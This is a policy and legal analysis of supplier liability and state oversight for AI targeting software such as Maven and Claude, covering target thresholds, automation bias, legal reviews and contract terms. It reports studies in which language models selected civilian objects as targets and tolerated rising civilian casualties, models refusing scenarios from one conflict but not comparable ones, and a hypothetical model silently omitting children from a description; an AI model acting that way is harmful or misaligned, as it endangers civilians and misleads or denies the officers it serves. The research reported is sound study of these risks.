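A restriction on a whole category of use is a weak basis for liability. Anthropic could forbid autonomous weapons in general without knowing that an attack on Minab was planned, and it had no means to stop one. Treating every permitted use as the supplier's own choice would also make it safest for suppliers to accept "any lawful use", ask no questions and leave all decisions to the customer.

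A supplier that can watch and intervene is in a different position. Suppose a company runs filters on its own servers that repeatedly flag requests to find working clinics for attack, and its staff read the flags but keep the service running. They have the knowledge that the customary test requires of an accomplice, and they could have withdrawn help that made a real difference to the crimes. A clause permitting any lawful use would not protect them, because the attacks were unlawful and they knew it. The same clause raises no such problem for a developer that never sees a prompt.

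In a claim for damages, a usage restriction might help the supplier meet the warning condition of the government contractor defence. Amodei's emails about autonomous warfare look like such a warning. If the Pentagon had used Claude to select and attack people without human approval and the model had made a mistake, Anthropic could have shown that it had advised against that use. A competitor that knew of a similar weakness and signed without mentioning it would have a weaker defence.

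The power to alter a model carries more responsibility than the power to forbid a use. Suppose a developer trains its model to protect privacy, and the model therefore leaves children out of its description of a building. An officer reads the description and approves a strike. If no official requested or knew about that behaviour, it was the company's design choice, and after *Hencely* the company would struggle to present it as a military decision. The company could still argue that the officer should have checked another source.

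The real-time exception that Michael described would have involved a supplier most directly in a strike. A company that approved a particular operation by phone would have known what the military was about to do and agreed to it, so it could hardly claim afterwards that it had only supplied the software.

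## How much the software shapes the decision

Most suppliers influence strikes by building the lists, scores and summaries that officers read, but never approve a particular strike. Military officials answer worries about this influence by saying that a person remains in charge. In a March 2026 video that DefenseScoop reported, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot."

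Even if Cooper is right about every strike in Iran, the decisions might still have depended heavily on the software. Cases where the software was wrong would show whether they did. If officers usually notice the error and reject the target, their judgment is largely independent of what the supplier built, but if they usually approve the target, they repeat the supplier's error.

### How a threshold changes the list

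A detection model gives each building a score for how closely it resembles a military site, and someone has to choose the score at which a building goes on the list. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an area contains 10,000 buildings, 200 of them military, and the army can run the model on a strict or a looser setting.

| | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Military buildings flagged | 160 | 190 |
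| Civilian buildings flagged | 98 | 490 |
| All buildings flagged | 258 | 680 |
| Share of flagged buildings that are military | 62% | 28% |
| Military buildings missed | 40 | 10 |

The commander has the same authority under both settings and can reject anything on the list. But the looser setting adds 422 buildings, and only 30 of them, about 7 percent, are military. The longer list can also make the staff's checks less thorough. At half an hour for each building, checking the strict list takes 129 hours and checking the looser one takes 340. If the staff have only 129 hours, they can spend about 11 minutes on each building on the looser list.

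Neither setting is always right. The strict setting misses 40 buildings, and the commander won't learn of them unless another source identifies them. An army that expects missiles from those buildings may have good reason to loosen the setting, if it also finds people to check the longer list.

A supplier's published error rate can hide how much of a target list is wrong. In the larger area, where military buildings are rare, the strict setting wrongly flags 98 of 9,800 civilian buildings. That is an error rate of 1 percent, but only 62 percent of the buildings on the list are military. In a district of 400 buildings where half are military, the same model would flag 160 military buildings and 2 civilian ones, so about 99 percent of the list would be military. An officer who hears "1 percent error" and assumes that 99 percent of the list is military will be badly wrong in the larger area.

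Responsibility for the list depends on who chose the setting and what they knew. A commander who picks the looser setting after seeing these figures has made a military decision, and the supplier has only carried it out. If an update changes the default and nobody tells the military, the supplier has added 392 more civilian buildings to the commander's list without anyone ordering it.

### The dispute over Lavender

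Accounts of Lavender, the Israeli system for scoring suspected militants, disagree about where humans made the decision. Scharf and Bazzy cite reports that analysts often spent twenty seconds on each target. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted.

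Kahn and colleagues make this correction in a footnote to a paper about something else, which is not enough to settle the matter. The two accounts are compatible, since commanders could have set a low threshold and analysts could then have hurried through the names it produced. If Kahn and colleagues are right, more of the responsibility belongs to the commanders who decided how much doubt to accept, and less to the analysts or the software. The list would be no more accurate, though, because a threshold that lets in one wrong name in ten does so no matter who set it.

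### Whether officers reject wrong advice

A careful reviewer can still remove the civilian buildings from a bad target list. Automation bias makes this less likely, but researchers have rarely measured it in people in the military. To do so, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

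Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After practising, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

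The cadets did much better than the public. When the AI was wrong on an easier aircraft, where a participant could have seen the mistake, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These switches made up 3.9 percent of the cadets' easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and 9.0 percent of the public's.

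Even the lower rate matters when the list is long. If officers accepted 8 percent of the false matches in the invented example, they would approve about 8 civilian buildings on the strict setting and 39 on the looser one, despite being equally careful in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in 44 to 45 percent of these trials, and they take this as a sign that distrust of algorithms is the more common problem. That figure probably overstates distrust, because they counted advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer. The number of trials is about what one would expect if they included people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

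Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference to the cadets, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told it had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that what a supplier tells the military about its testing can affect how readily officers accept the product's output.

The experiment probably understates automation bias in real targeting. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using Maven sees the model's yellow box together with the picture. The cadets were working for a little course credit, with nobody's life at stake and no list of hundreds of targets to finish. The design also could not measure errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the software raised no alert, such as when nobody questions an outdated label.

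More accurate software may not solve the problem. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. After a thousand correct labels, an officer has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Total errors may still fall because the software makes fewer, but the officer becomes less likely to catch those that remain.

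### What language models recommend

Kahn and colleagues randomly varied whether the advice was correct. Two other studies examined the advice language models actually give when asked to plan military action.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Experts in military law wrote checklists for judging the answers. Where a legal limit applied, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended something lawful 92.0 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0 percent. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 percent. Compressing one of these to suit weaker hardware reduced its score from 31.0 to 7.5 percent.

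The 92 percent comes from scenarios built around legal dilemmas, such as human shields and military sites beside protected buildings, so it does not mean that 8 in 100 of the targets Claude helps with are unlawful. The scoring also has a weakness, because Li and colleagues used three of the nine language models being tested to apply the checklists.

Why the models failed matters more to an officer than their exact scores. Li and colleagues found that models mostly failed because they did not recognise that a legal limit applied. Targeting protected sites made up 27 percent of the violations. If a summary leaves out a clinic, it reads as if there were no clinic there, so the officer gets no warning of the omission.

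The models also differed in what they refused. All the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused one set in the former Soviet states, although the violence was comparable. The same tool could therefore work in one war and refuse a commander's requests in another, for reasons unrelated to the law.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated crises in which models chose actions over several turns. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 all selected civilian objects as targets. LLaMA-3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The models' tolerance for civilian casualties also rose as the crises went on.

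These are older, general-purpose models, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how a version adapted for the military would behave. In both studies, the models also had to choose a course of action, which goes beyond summarising reports or searching a database. The differences between models still matter for Maven, where the Pentagon has had to replace Claude. Drinkall argues that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. If so, the officials and Palantir staff who select the model help decide how much of that risk to accept.

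### Speed and the time to check

Officers need time to catch a wrong label or a missing clinic, but the war in Iran moved very fast. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. By 5 March the total had passed 2,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and Cooper called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

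The pace of strikes doesn't show how much time anyone had to check each target, because most of the work on a target can happen long before the strike. A thousand targets in 24 hours, for example, works out at one every 86 seconds, but that is only the average time between strikes.

According to Defense One (2026), intelligence staff at Central Command build a database of thousands of possible targets, which planners later turn into a war plan. Much of this work, including matching weapons to targets and giving legal advice, can be finished before a war begins. If ten teams had spent 100 days preparing the first day's 1,000 targets, a team could have spent a full day on each one. The strike rate would be the same if one team had rushed through the list the night before, so the rate alone doesn't show how much time went into each target.

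Preparing targets early is also risky because a target that staff checked thoroughly two years ago may have changed since. For the opening wave, which included the Minab school, the question is therefore more when someone last checked each target than whether officers had enough time on the day.

The pace of strikes after the first day is better evidence of time pressure than the first day's total. If the database had held 5,000 prepared targets, 1,000 strikes on the first day and 400 a day after that would have used them up in 11 days. Staff would then have had to develop new targets as fast as the aircraft struck them. The real size of the database is not public, so nobody outside the military can say whether or when this happened.

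Reported savings in staff are just as hard to interpret. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *MWI Podcast* (2024) specifies that the comparison was about how efficiently the corps could target artillery. The comparison does not measure how often either team was wrong. If most of the 2,000 people were copying coordinates from one system to another, replacing them removes copying mistakes without any loss of judgment, but if some of them were independently checking the targets, the smaller team has fewer chances to catch an error.

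Commanders could use the time the software saves to check each target again or to process more targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, who believes militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as they can. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, commanders are mostly choosing more targets, although a supplier encourages that choice when it advertises how many targets its product can process.

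### Maven's first years in Somalia

Simulations cannot show whether more civilians die once a military adopts such software. In a November 2026 study for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, Shabibi examined this question in Somalia, where US special forces began using Maven's early vision models in December 2017. Airwars has a record of alleged US strikes there since 2007. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars draws on official statements, news reports, photos, videos, social media posts and internal military documents obtained by journalists.

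The study compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures in the first three rows, and the last row follows from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
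| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so came from the higher number of deaths per strike. The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be chance, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

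Maven was also only one of several changes. In March 2017, President Trump signed a directive that declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom to attack, according to The War Horse, a news site about the US military. Before that, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The earlier period is also an imperfect baseline, because about eight of its 24 months came after the directive.

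The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused the extra deaths, because Shabibi would have needed to know which strikes used AI, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The figures also do not show that Maven was harmless, and they do not support the claim that it made strikes safer. Still, even more people might have died under the looser rules without it.

Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. They are also too old to describe Maven in 2026.

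### The case that software reduces error

Defenders of this software point out that soldiers make terrible mistakes without it. Heller estimates that human misidentification caused half or more of civilian deaths in some wars. Software that was wrong less often could save lives even if officers trusted it too much.

The best example from Kahn and colleagues is Iran Air Flight 655. They say the Aegis system aboard the USS Vincennes had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and shot it down. Had the crew trusted the system more, 290 people would have lived. The example does not fully clear the supplier, because it may be a design fault if a frightened crew can easily overlook a correct reading. The passengers' relatives alleged something close to this. The example shows that keeping people independent of the software does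 not guarantee a better decision.

Software can also detect things that people would have missed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had not seen, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Whether the people inside were fighters is disputed. A survivor called Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he was a farm worker on his way home with two friends, both of whom died. The US military rejected his account.

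Even if Barakat told the truth, the model made no mistake, because it correctly detected a vehicle. People had to judge who was inside, but without the detection they would have had no decision to make about that vehicle and no reason to attack it. Wider evidence improves targeting only if someone has the time and information to work out what it means.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". That may be true, but the company has published no figures that would let anyone test the claim. Al-Monitor reported that neither Palantir nor the Pentagon would comment on how Maven had performed in Iran.

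Without revealing any target, the Pentagon could publish how often officers reject what the software proposes. It would also have to publish how accurate the lists are, because the proper rejection rate depends on their accuracy. In the invented example, officers who checked the looser list properly would reject about 72 percent of it. If they rejected only 5 percent, they would have approved at least 456 civilian buildings. On the list from the district where half the buildings are military, a rejection rate of 1 percent would not be a concern.

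## Whether the state can check what it buys

The Pentagon can publish how often officers reject Maven's proposals only if it measures this itself. Being able to make such measurements also matters when someone has to answer for a strike. Boutin's argument that a state must test what it buys assumes that the state can. Testing requires people with the right skills, access to the relevant parts of the software and a contract that allows them to inspect it.

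### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state that buys a weapon has the same duty as one that builds it, and cannot meet that duty by pointing to a supplier's assurance. In this check, known as a legal review, reviewers consider how forces are expected to use the system, including whether they can aim it at a particular military target. They do not assess each later attack, which is covered by the separate duty to verify targets.

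Assaad and Dorsey hold in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) that Article 36 arguably reflects customary law and so binds even states outside the Protocol, such as the United States, though other scholars disagree. The disagreement matters little for weapons, because Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of them since the 1970s, but it could determine whether software that the Pentagon does not class as a weapon is reviewed at all.

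The Protocol does not define "means or method of warfare". Lawyers usually take means to be weapons and the equipment used to attack with them, and methods to be the ways forces use them. On a narrow reading, decision-support software is neither, because it only informs people. Binoculars and radios also help an army to attack, and nobody reviews them under Article 36. The argument for a wider reading is that this software, unlike binoculars, ranks targets. Software that determines which buildings an officer considers has changed how the army chooses what to attack, and that seems to be a method. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the whole software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

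The wider reading is more persuasive if it is limited by function. A state would review software that finds, ranks or describes targets, but not software that only stores or transmits data. Maven's detection models would need a review, but the cloud servers they run on would not. A general-purpose language model would need a review once somebody connected it to Maven and told it to rank targets.

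Passing a review does not make later use lawful. Assaad and Dorsey accept that Lavender and Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, could in principle have passed, because the problems came mostly from how the army used them and how many targets they produced. Reviewers could address this by attaching conditions, such as requiring a recent image of every target before approval. These conditions would work only if someone later checked that units followed them.

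### When a model changes after review

Two years after a legal review, a supplier may have changed its software dozens of times, while a missile would be much the same. Assaad and Dorsey conclude that a single review before deployment is no longer enough for systems that change, and that states may need continuous or repeated reviews. They also note that a system's function can change, as when operators adapted Project Maven's video-analysis tool for targeting. A review of the tool's original use would not have covered targeting, even if the code had stayed the same.

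An update can also reduce a model's total errors while increasing the most dangerous ones. Suppose a military tests a model on 1,000 buildings, 100 of which are schools or clinics. The old version mislabels 60 buildings, including 4 schools or clinics. The new version mislabels 40, but 12 of them are schools or clinics. A supplier that reports only the overall result can truthfully say that errors have fallen by a third, although errors on these protected buildings have tripled.

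Lawyers cannot fully review every weekly release, but they do not need to. The military could run each release against a fixed set of test cases and ask lawyers to review it if results for protected sites got worse, or if the release changed a default threshold, a data source or the system's function. It should keep the test cases from the supplier, which might otherwise tune the model to them. It would also have to track its own changes, because Maven's users can build and release functions themselves.

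None of these checks work if the customer doesn't know that an update is coming. Pirate Wires' *How the Military Is Using Palantir* describes an Anthropic update that crippled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin's account of the agency's problems was milder. A public health agency can usually wait for a fix, but a targeting team in the middle of a campaign may not be able to.

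### What US rules cover

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. With some exceptions, senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

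Toh and Ayoub report that, as of 2019, the Pentagon had never required a weapon to go through the senior review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that had changed. They also note that the 2012 directive called for testing to "ensure" that systems would minimise failures, whereas the 2023 version calls only for "sufficient confidence".

For decision support, the directive's scope is the bigger problem. If an officer picks a building from a list in Maven and a ship fires a missile at it, an operator has selected the target, so the directive requires no senior review of the software that produced the list. Its strictest rules apply to weapons that act without a person, and it sets no standard for the information a person relies on.

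President Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, partly filled this gap. Toh and Ayoub read it as applying to AI that identifies targets. It required impact assessments, testing and staff training for uses it called high-impact, but agencies could waive these requirements for a year at a time and renew the waivers indefinitely.

President Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with a new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. But according to a summary by Carahsoft, a reseller of software to the government, the new memorandum also requires agencies to guarantee, by contract or otherwise, that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval. Agencies must also test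 systems rigorously throughout. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects such principles to become contract requirements. A contract could then stop a supplier from changing Maven's ranking unannounced, although an official can approve a change without understanding what it does.

Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. One of Trump's aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would manage the risks of any revision that compressed testing or limited human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new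 text. Congress may act separately, for example through the House committee's defence bill. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Rules also need people to apply them. Toh and Ayoub report that Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, which oversees 268 weapons systems, and ended its contractor support. A 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, had found that the Pentagon lacked the staff or tools to check whether companies followed its AI principles. The Pentagon was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor", and the vendors often left out basic details of how their algorithms worked. It has since relied on Scale AI, which also supplies it with language models, to develop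 a framework for testing such models.

The military can test this software well when it tries. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's models correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. Those models are now out of date, but a buyer who had seen only the fair-weather result would have expected about twice the accuracy they achieved in snow.

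### The limits of "lawful by design"

Many states want companies to build legal compliance into military AI from the start, an idea known as "lawful by design". Bruun and Goussac, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, agree that design matters. A company's engineers may choose the training data, the method for classifying objects, the score at which the software classifies something as a target, the degree of autonomy and the conditions for testing. Each choice can affect whether an army is able to use the system lawfully. A model trained mostly on pictures of intact buildings, for example, may do badly in a city after a month of bombing.

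Bruun and Goussac doubt that companies can turn the Geneva Conventions into technical requirements on their own. They found few references to international humanitarian law on the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Palantir, Anduril, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin. That is weak evidence, because a company can employ lawyers without advertising it. But many suppliers are small start-ups and may not be able to afford the expertise.

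Even a company with excellent lawyers would lack facts it needs about a particular attack, because its engineers cannot tell in advance how many people will be in a building or how much military advantage destroying it would bring. Bruun and Goussac stress that a system designed to help with compliance can still contribute to a violation if untrained staff use it or if an army uses it somewhere it was not built for.

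They therefore want states to keep an independent ability to check suppliers' claims. This could mean testing by the government or a trusted third party, legal reviews, and contracts that require companies to disclose information relevant to IHL. States would also have to translate their legal duties into guidance that engineers can use. For example, the duty to "take feasible precautions" could become "show the date of the latest image and block approval if it is over 30 days old", which a programmer can build and a tester can check. The choice of 30 days would remain a military and legal judgment.

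If the state does not make these judgments, the engineers will make them by default. After a bad strike, officials could then say they bought a system designed to be lawful, and the company could say it built what the customer accepted.

### Testing the people as well as the model

In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey argue that a military can learn little from developers' current tests about how a language model will work in targeting. Developers set most of their own safety standards, and the tests that determine whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international humanitarian law or military decision support. Most tests also take place in static conditions, without a tired officer, an impatient superior or a queue of targets.

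Shoker and Dorsey want evaluators to test the whole arrangement, including the data, the interface, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. Existing studies cover only parts of it. *WARBENCH* involved no officers, and the West Point experiment did not use a real targeting system.

A fuller test could start from the error in Minab. The military would load 200 sites into a training copy of Maven, 20 of which had changed use since an analyst last reviewed them, and ask officers to work through the list at the speed of a real campaign. If they approved 15 of the 20 outdated sites when the screen showed no dates and 5 when it did, adding the dates would have prevented ten wrong approvals without any change to the model. A military can run this test without seeing the supplier's code or explaining how the model works, so the supplier's secrecy is not a good reason to skip it.

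Shoker and Dorsey would require proof before deployment that a system can operate within the law. Taken literally, this may be too much to ask, because no test covers every battlefield, and an army that waits for certainty will keep using older methods that also kill civilians by mistake. A workable version would require evidence that officers make serious errors no more often with the software than without it, when using it at the pace of real operations.

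The Pentagon has fewer people to gather such evidence. Shoker and Dorsey report that its office for reducing harm to civilians, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025. The Pentagon says the office had developed a layer of civilian information for Maven, and that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that saving time is not the same as being accurate. A layer of civilian information would have been very valuable if it had shown the Minab school, but not if it had just copied the old label faster.

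### Rented software and the cost of leaving

The government's ability to inspect or change software depends partly on how it buys it. Under US defence procurement rules, the government normally receives unlimited rights in software that a contractor develops for it entirely with public money. For commercial software, it usually receives the rights in the seller's ordinary licence, plus any others it negotiates. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon had bought Maven licences as a commercial item, although the military needs features that are rare in the commercial market. If public money paid for much of Maven, as Toh and Mullins write, buying it as a commercial item may have left the government with fewer rights. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which rights the government negotiated.

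Stanley describes Maven as a "software-as-a-service product", meaning that the customer pays for continued use while the supplier maintains the software. This saves the military from maintaining a complicated platform, but it may mean that investigators need Palantir's tools or staff to read the logs, even if the government keeps the data on its own classified network. Toh and Ayoub cite the F-35 fighter as a warning, because an early decision to leave its maintenance to Lockheed Martin made it hard for the Pentagon to oversee repairs and control costs.

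Control over definitions may matter more than control over code. A platform relies on an ontology, a set of definitions of the things it tracks and how they relate. If the ontology defined every building in a military compound as military, a school later fenced off from the compound might stay classified as military until somebody changed the entry. War on the Rocks argues that the military may have to accept some dependence on commercial platforms, but should keep the authority to set and change these definitions. This seems right, because what counts as a military building is more a legal question than a technical one.

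The state may also come to depend on a supplier for its target data. The Defense Intelligence Agency, whose data mislabelled the Minab school, has spent eight years building a system called MARS to replace its old intelligence database. Axios' *Palantir fights Pentagon over key intelligence contract* (2026) reports that Palantir has protested against the project, arguing that the agency is wasting money and breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product. If Palantir won the work, one company could supply both the database and the map that displays it. The school's label showed that public ownership does not guarantee accuracy, but it lets the government correct an entry or change the system without asking a supplier.

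The difficulty of switching suppliers weakens the government's threat to leave one that refuses access. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October 2026 that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. Claude is only one component of Maven, and replacing the whole system would mean moving its data connections, custom functions and more than 100,000 users.

Making Maven a permanent programme could improve the state's checks, deepen its dependence on the supplier, or both. In his memo of 9 March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability for performance. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that he set a deadline of the end of September for the transition and moved all Maven contracts to an existing Army agreement with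 Palantir. He also made the Pentagon's research and engineering office responsible for authorising the system to run on military networks, which includes accepting its security risks. The same office may adjust the timetable if a task would slow delivery to the forces. An office that both approves the system and protects its schedule has a reason to overlook problems. The testing standards are not public, so nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether they cover more than security and reliability.

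### The Army's 2025 memo

On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, warned in a memo that the Army could not control who saw what in an early version of Next Generation Command and Control, or verify that the software was secure. The system, which Anduril, Palantir, Microsoft and other companies were developing, connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. "We cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). If a system with that fault had contributed to a wrongful strike, investigators might have been unable to establish who had looked at the target or what they had seen.

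Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said the concerns had been addressed in the normal course of development. Palantir said "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform", The Sunday Guardian reported. The Army told reporters it had mitigated the problems immediately. The system was a prototype and is separate from Maven, so the memo does not prove that Maven has the same faults.

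Army officials now describe much closer checking. Every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system, and security teams keep scanning it while it is in use (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of the system's common data layer, with Palantir as a partner (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). The episode supports the view that a state can find and fix serious faults when an official has the authority to look. But security scans look for ways an intruder could get in, so they won't detect a school wrongly listed in the database as a barracks.

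### Contract terms that match control to responsibility

A contract can require whoever controls a part of the system to share what the state needs to know about that part. The table sets out five such terms and compares them with what is public about the Maven, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreements. Parts of all these agreements remain secret, so a term missing from the public record may still exist.

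| Term | What the supplier would have to do | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hand over test results, default thresholds, limits of the training data and known conditions for failure | No such requirement is known |
| Audit | Let government testers examine the software and the data needed to monitor it | Maven's data rights are not public |
| Logging | Record the software version, the age of each label and what each officer saw, in a form the government can read by itself | Claude's government version scored the risk of prompts, and Anthropic could not read the scores. Maven's terms are not public |
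| Notice of changes | Describe each update and allow time to test it | The Pentagon decided when to install new versions of Claude. NSPM-11 calls for federal approval of changes to fielded systems |
| Duty to warn | Report serious faults promptly, including those found with other customers | No general duty is known, though Anthropic did warn about autonomous warfare |

The duty to warn is the most useful of the five for hidden faults, because the supplier often learns of them first. It should cover near misses as well as deaths. If a commercial customer finds that the platform drops the date when it merges two records, the military needs to know before it attacks a building based on a merged record. Officers should also have a duty to report wrong labels to the company that can correct the model.

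These terms would create records showing whether an official approved the feature that failed, which matters for the contractor defence. They would also help a court or inquiry determine whether a supplier hid a fault or an officer ignored a warning.

### Whether the terms would slow delivery

Military leaders fear that more checks would leave forces without tools they need. In *Army leaders*, a U.S. Army article about the same command system, one of them describes the biggest risk to national security as "not moving fast enough". The worry is reasonable, because a compulsory test period could delay a fix for a dangerous fault or leave a base using an old model while the enemy changes its drones. A contract could allow urgent updates to be installed immediately, provided that a named official approved each one and testers examined it soon afterwards.

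Suppliers might also stay away. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which Bowne counts among the biggest obstacles. They preferred flexible, negotiated contracts that allow iterative development, and disliked fixed requirements not found in the commercial market.

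His findings are a stronger argument against requiring a long list of identical clauses in every purchase than against the five terms themselves. Companies that develop software in short cycles already keep records of versions and test results, so sharing them need not slow the work much. Audits are harder because a company may fear that its trade secrets will reach a competitor. Government testers could examine sensitive parts under confidentiality rules, and many tests need only the finished product. The Pentagon could also limit the full set of terms to software that affects targets, and pay small companies for the extra work.

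Suppliers have their own reason to accept, because a dated record of disclosures, warnings and approved updates is the best evidence they could have for the contractor defence. For a company that updates its software every week, keeping that record may cost less than trying to reconstruct it after a strike.

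## When the supplier and the attacking state are in different countries

In the Minab case, the supplier and the attacking forces were both American, so one government had power over both. But many armies use foreign software in combat. The supplier's home state can refuse an export licence, or order or ask the company to stop a service. That gives the home state some control over the decision environment of an army it does not command. The attacking state is still responsible for its strikes because its organs carry them out, but the home state may have broken duties of its own.

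### When supplying software counts as assistance

Under Article 16 of the 2001 Articles, a state is responsible for assisting another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of that act and would itself have broken the law by committing it. The International Law Commission's commentary adds that the help must contribute significantly to the act and be given "with a view to facilitating" it. Lawyers disagree about whether that phrase means the state must want the violation or only know that it is helping.

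Article 16 covers any kind of help, so software and cloud services can count, but the help must come from a state. A private company's sale is not normally an act of its home state. The state does act when its own agency sends target data to an ally. It also acts when its officials license an export, though it is debatable whether permission alone amounts to assistance. If a cloud service needs no licence, the home state may have done nothing that Article 16 could apply to.

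In Boutin's example, a state gives an ally AI-generated targets to check further, but the ally attacks them without adequate human approval. The assisting state becomes responsible once it knows about this, perhaps because the same targeting mistakes keep recurring. Knowledge is easier to prove for a continuing service than for a single delivery. A state that shipped shells in January can say it knew nothing about the clinics its ally bombed in June, but a state that still sends target lists every day after months of credible reports of such bombings cannot claim ignorance.

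### The duty to ensure respect

Common Article 1, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions, also concerns other states' conduct. Boutin reads it as arguably forbidding a state to assist violations and requiring it to try to make other states comply. This duty applies if the state knew or should have known about the violations. It applies whatever the state supplies, so it can cover software, cloud services and satellite images as well as weapons. A state can fulfil it by making an effort, for example by questioning the buyer, attaching conditions or ending the supply, even if the violation still occurs.

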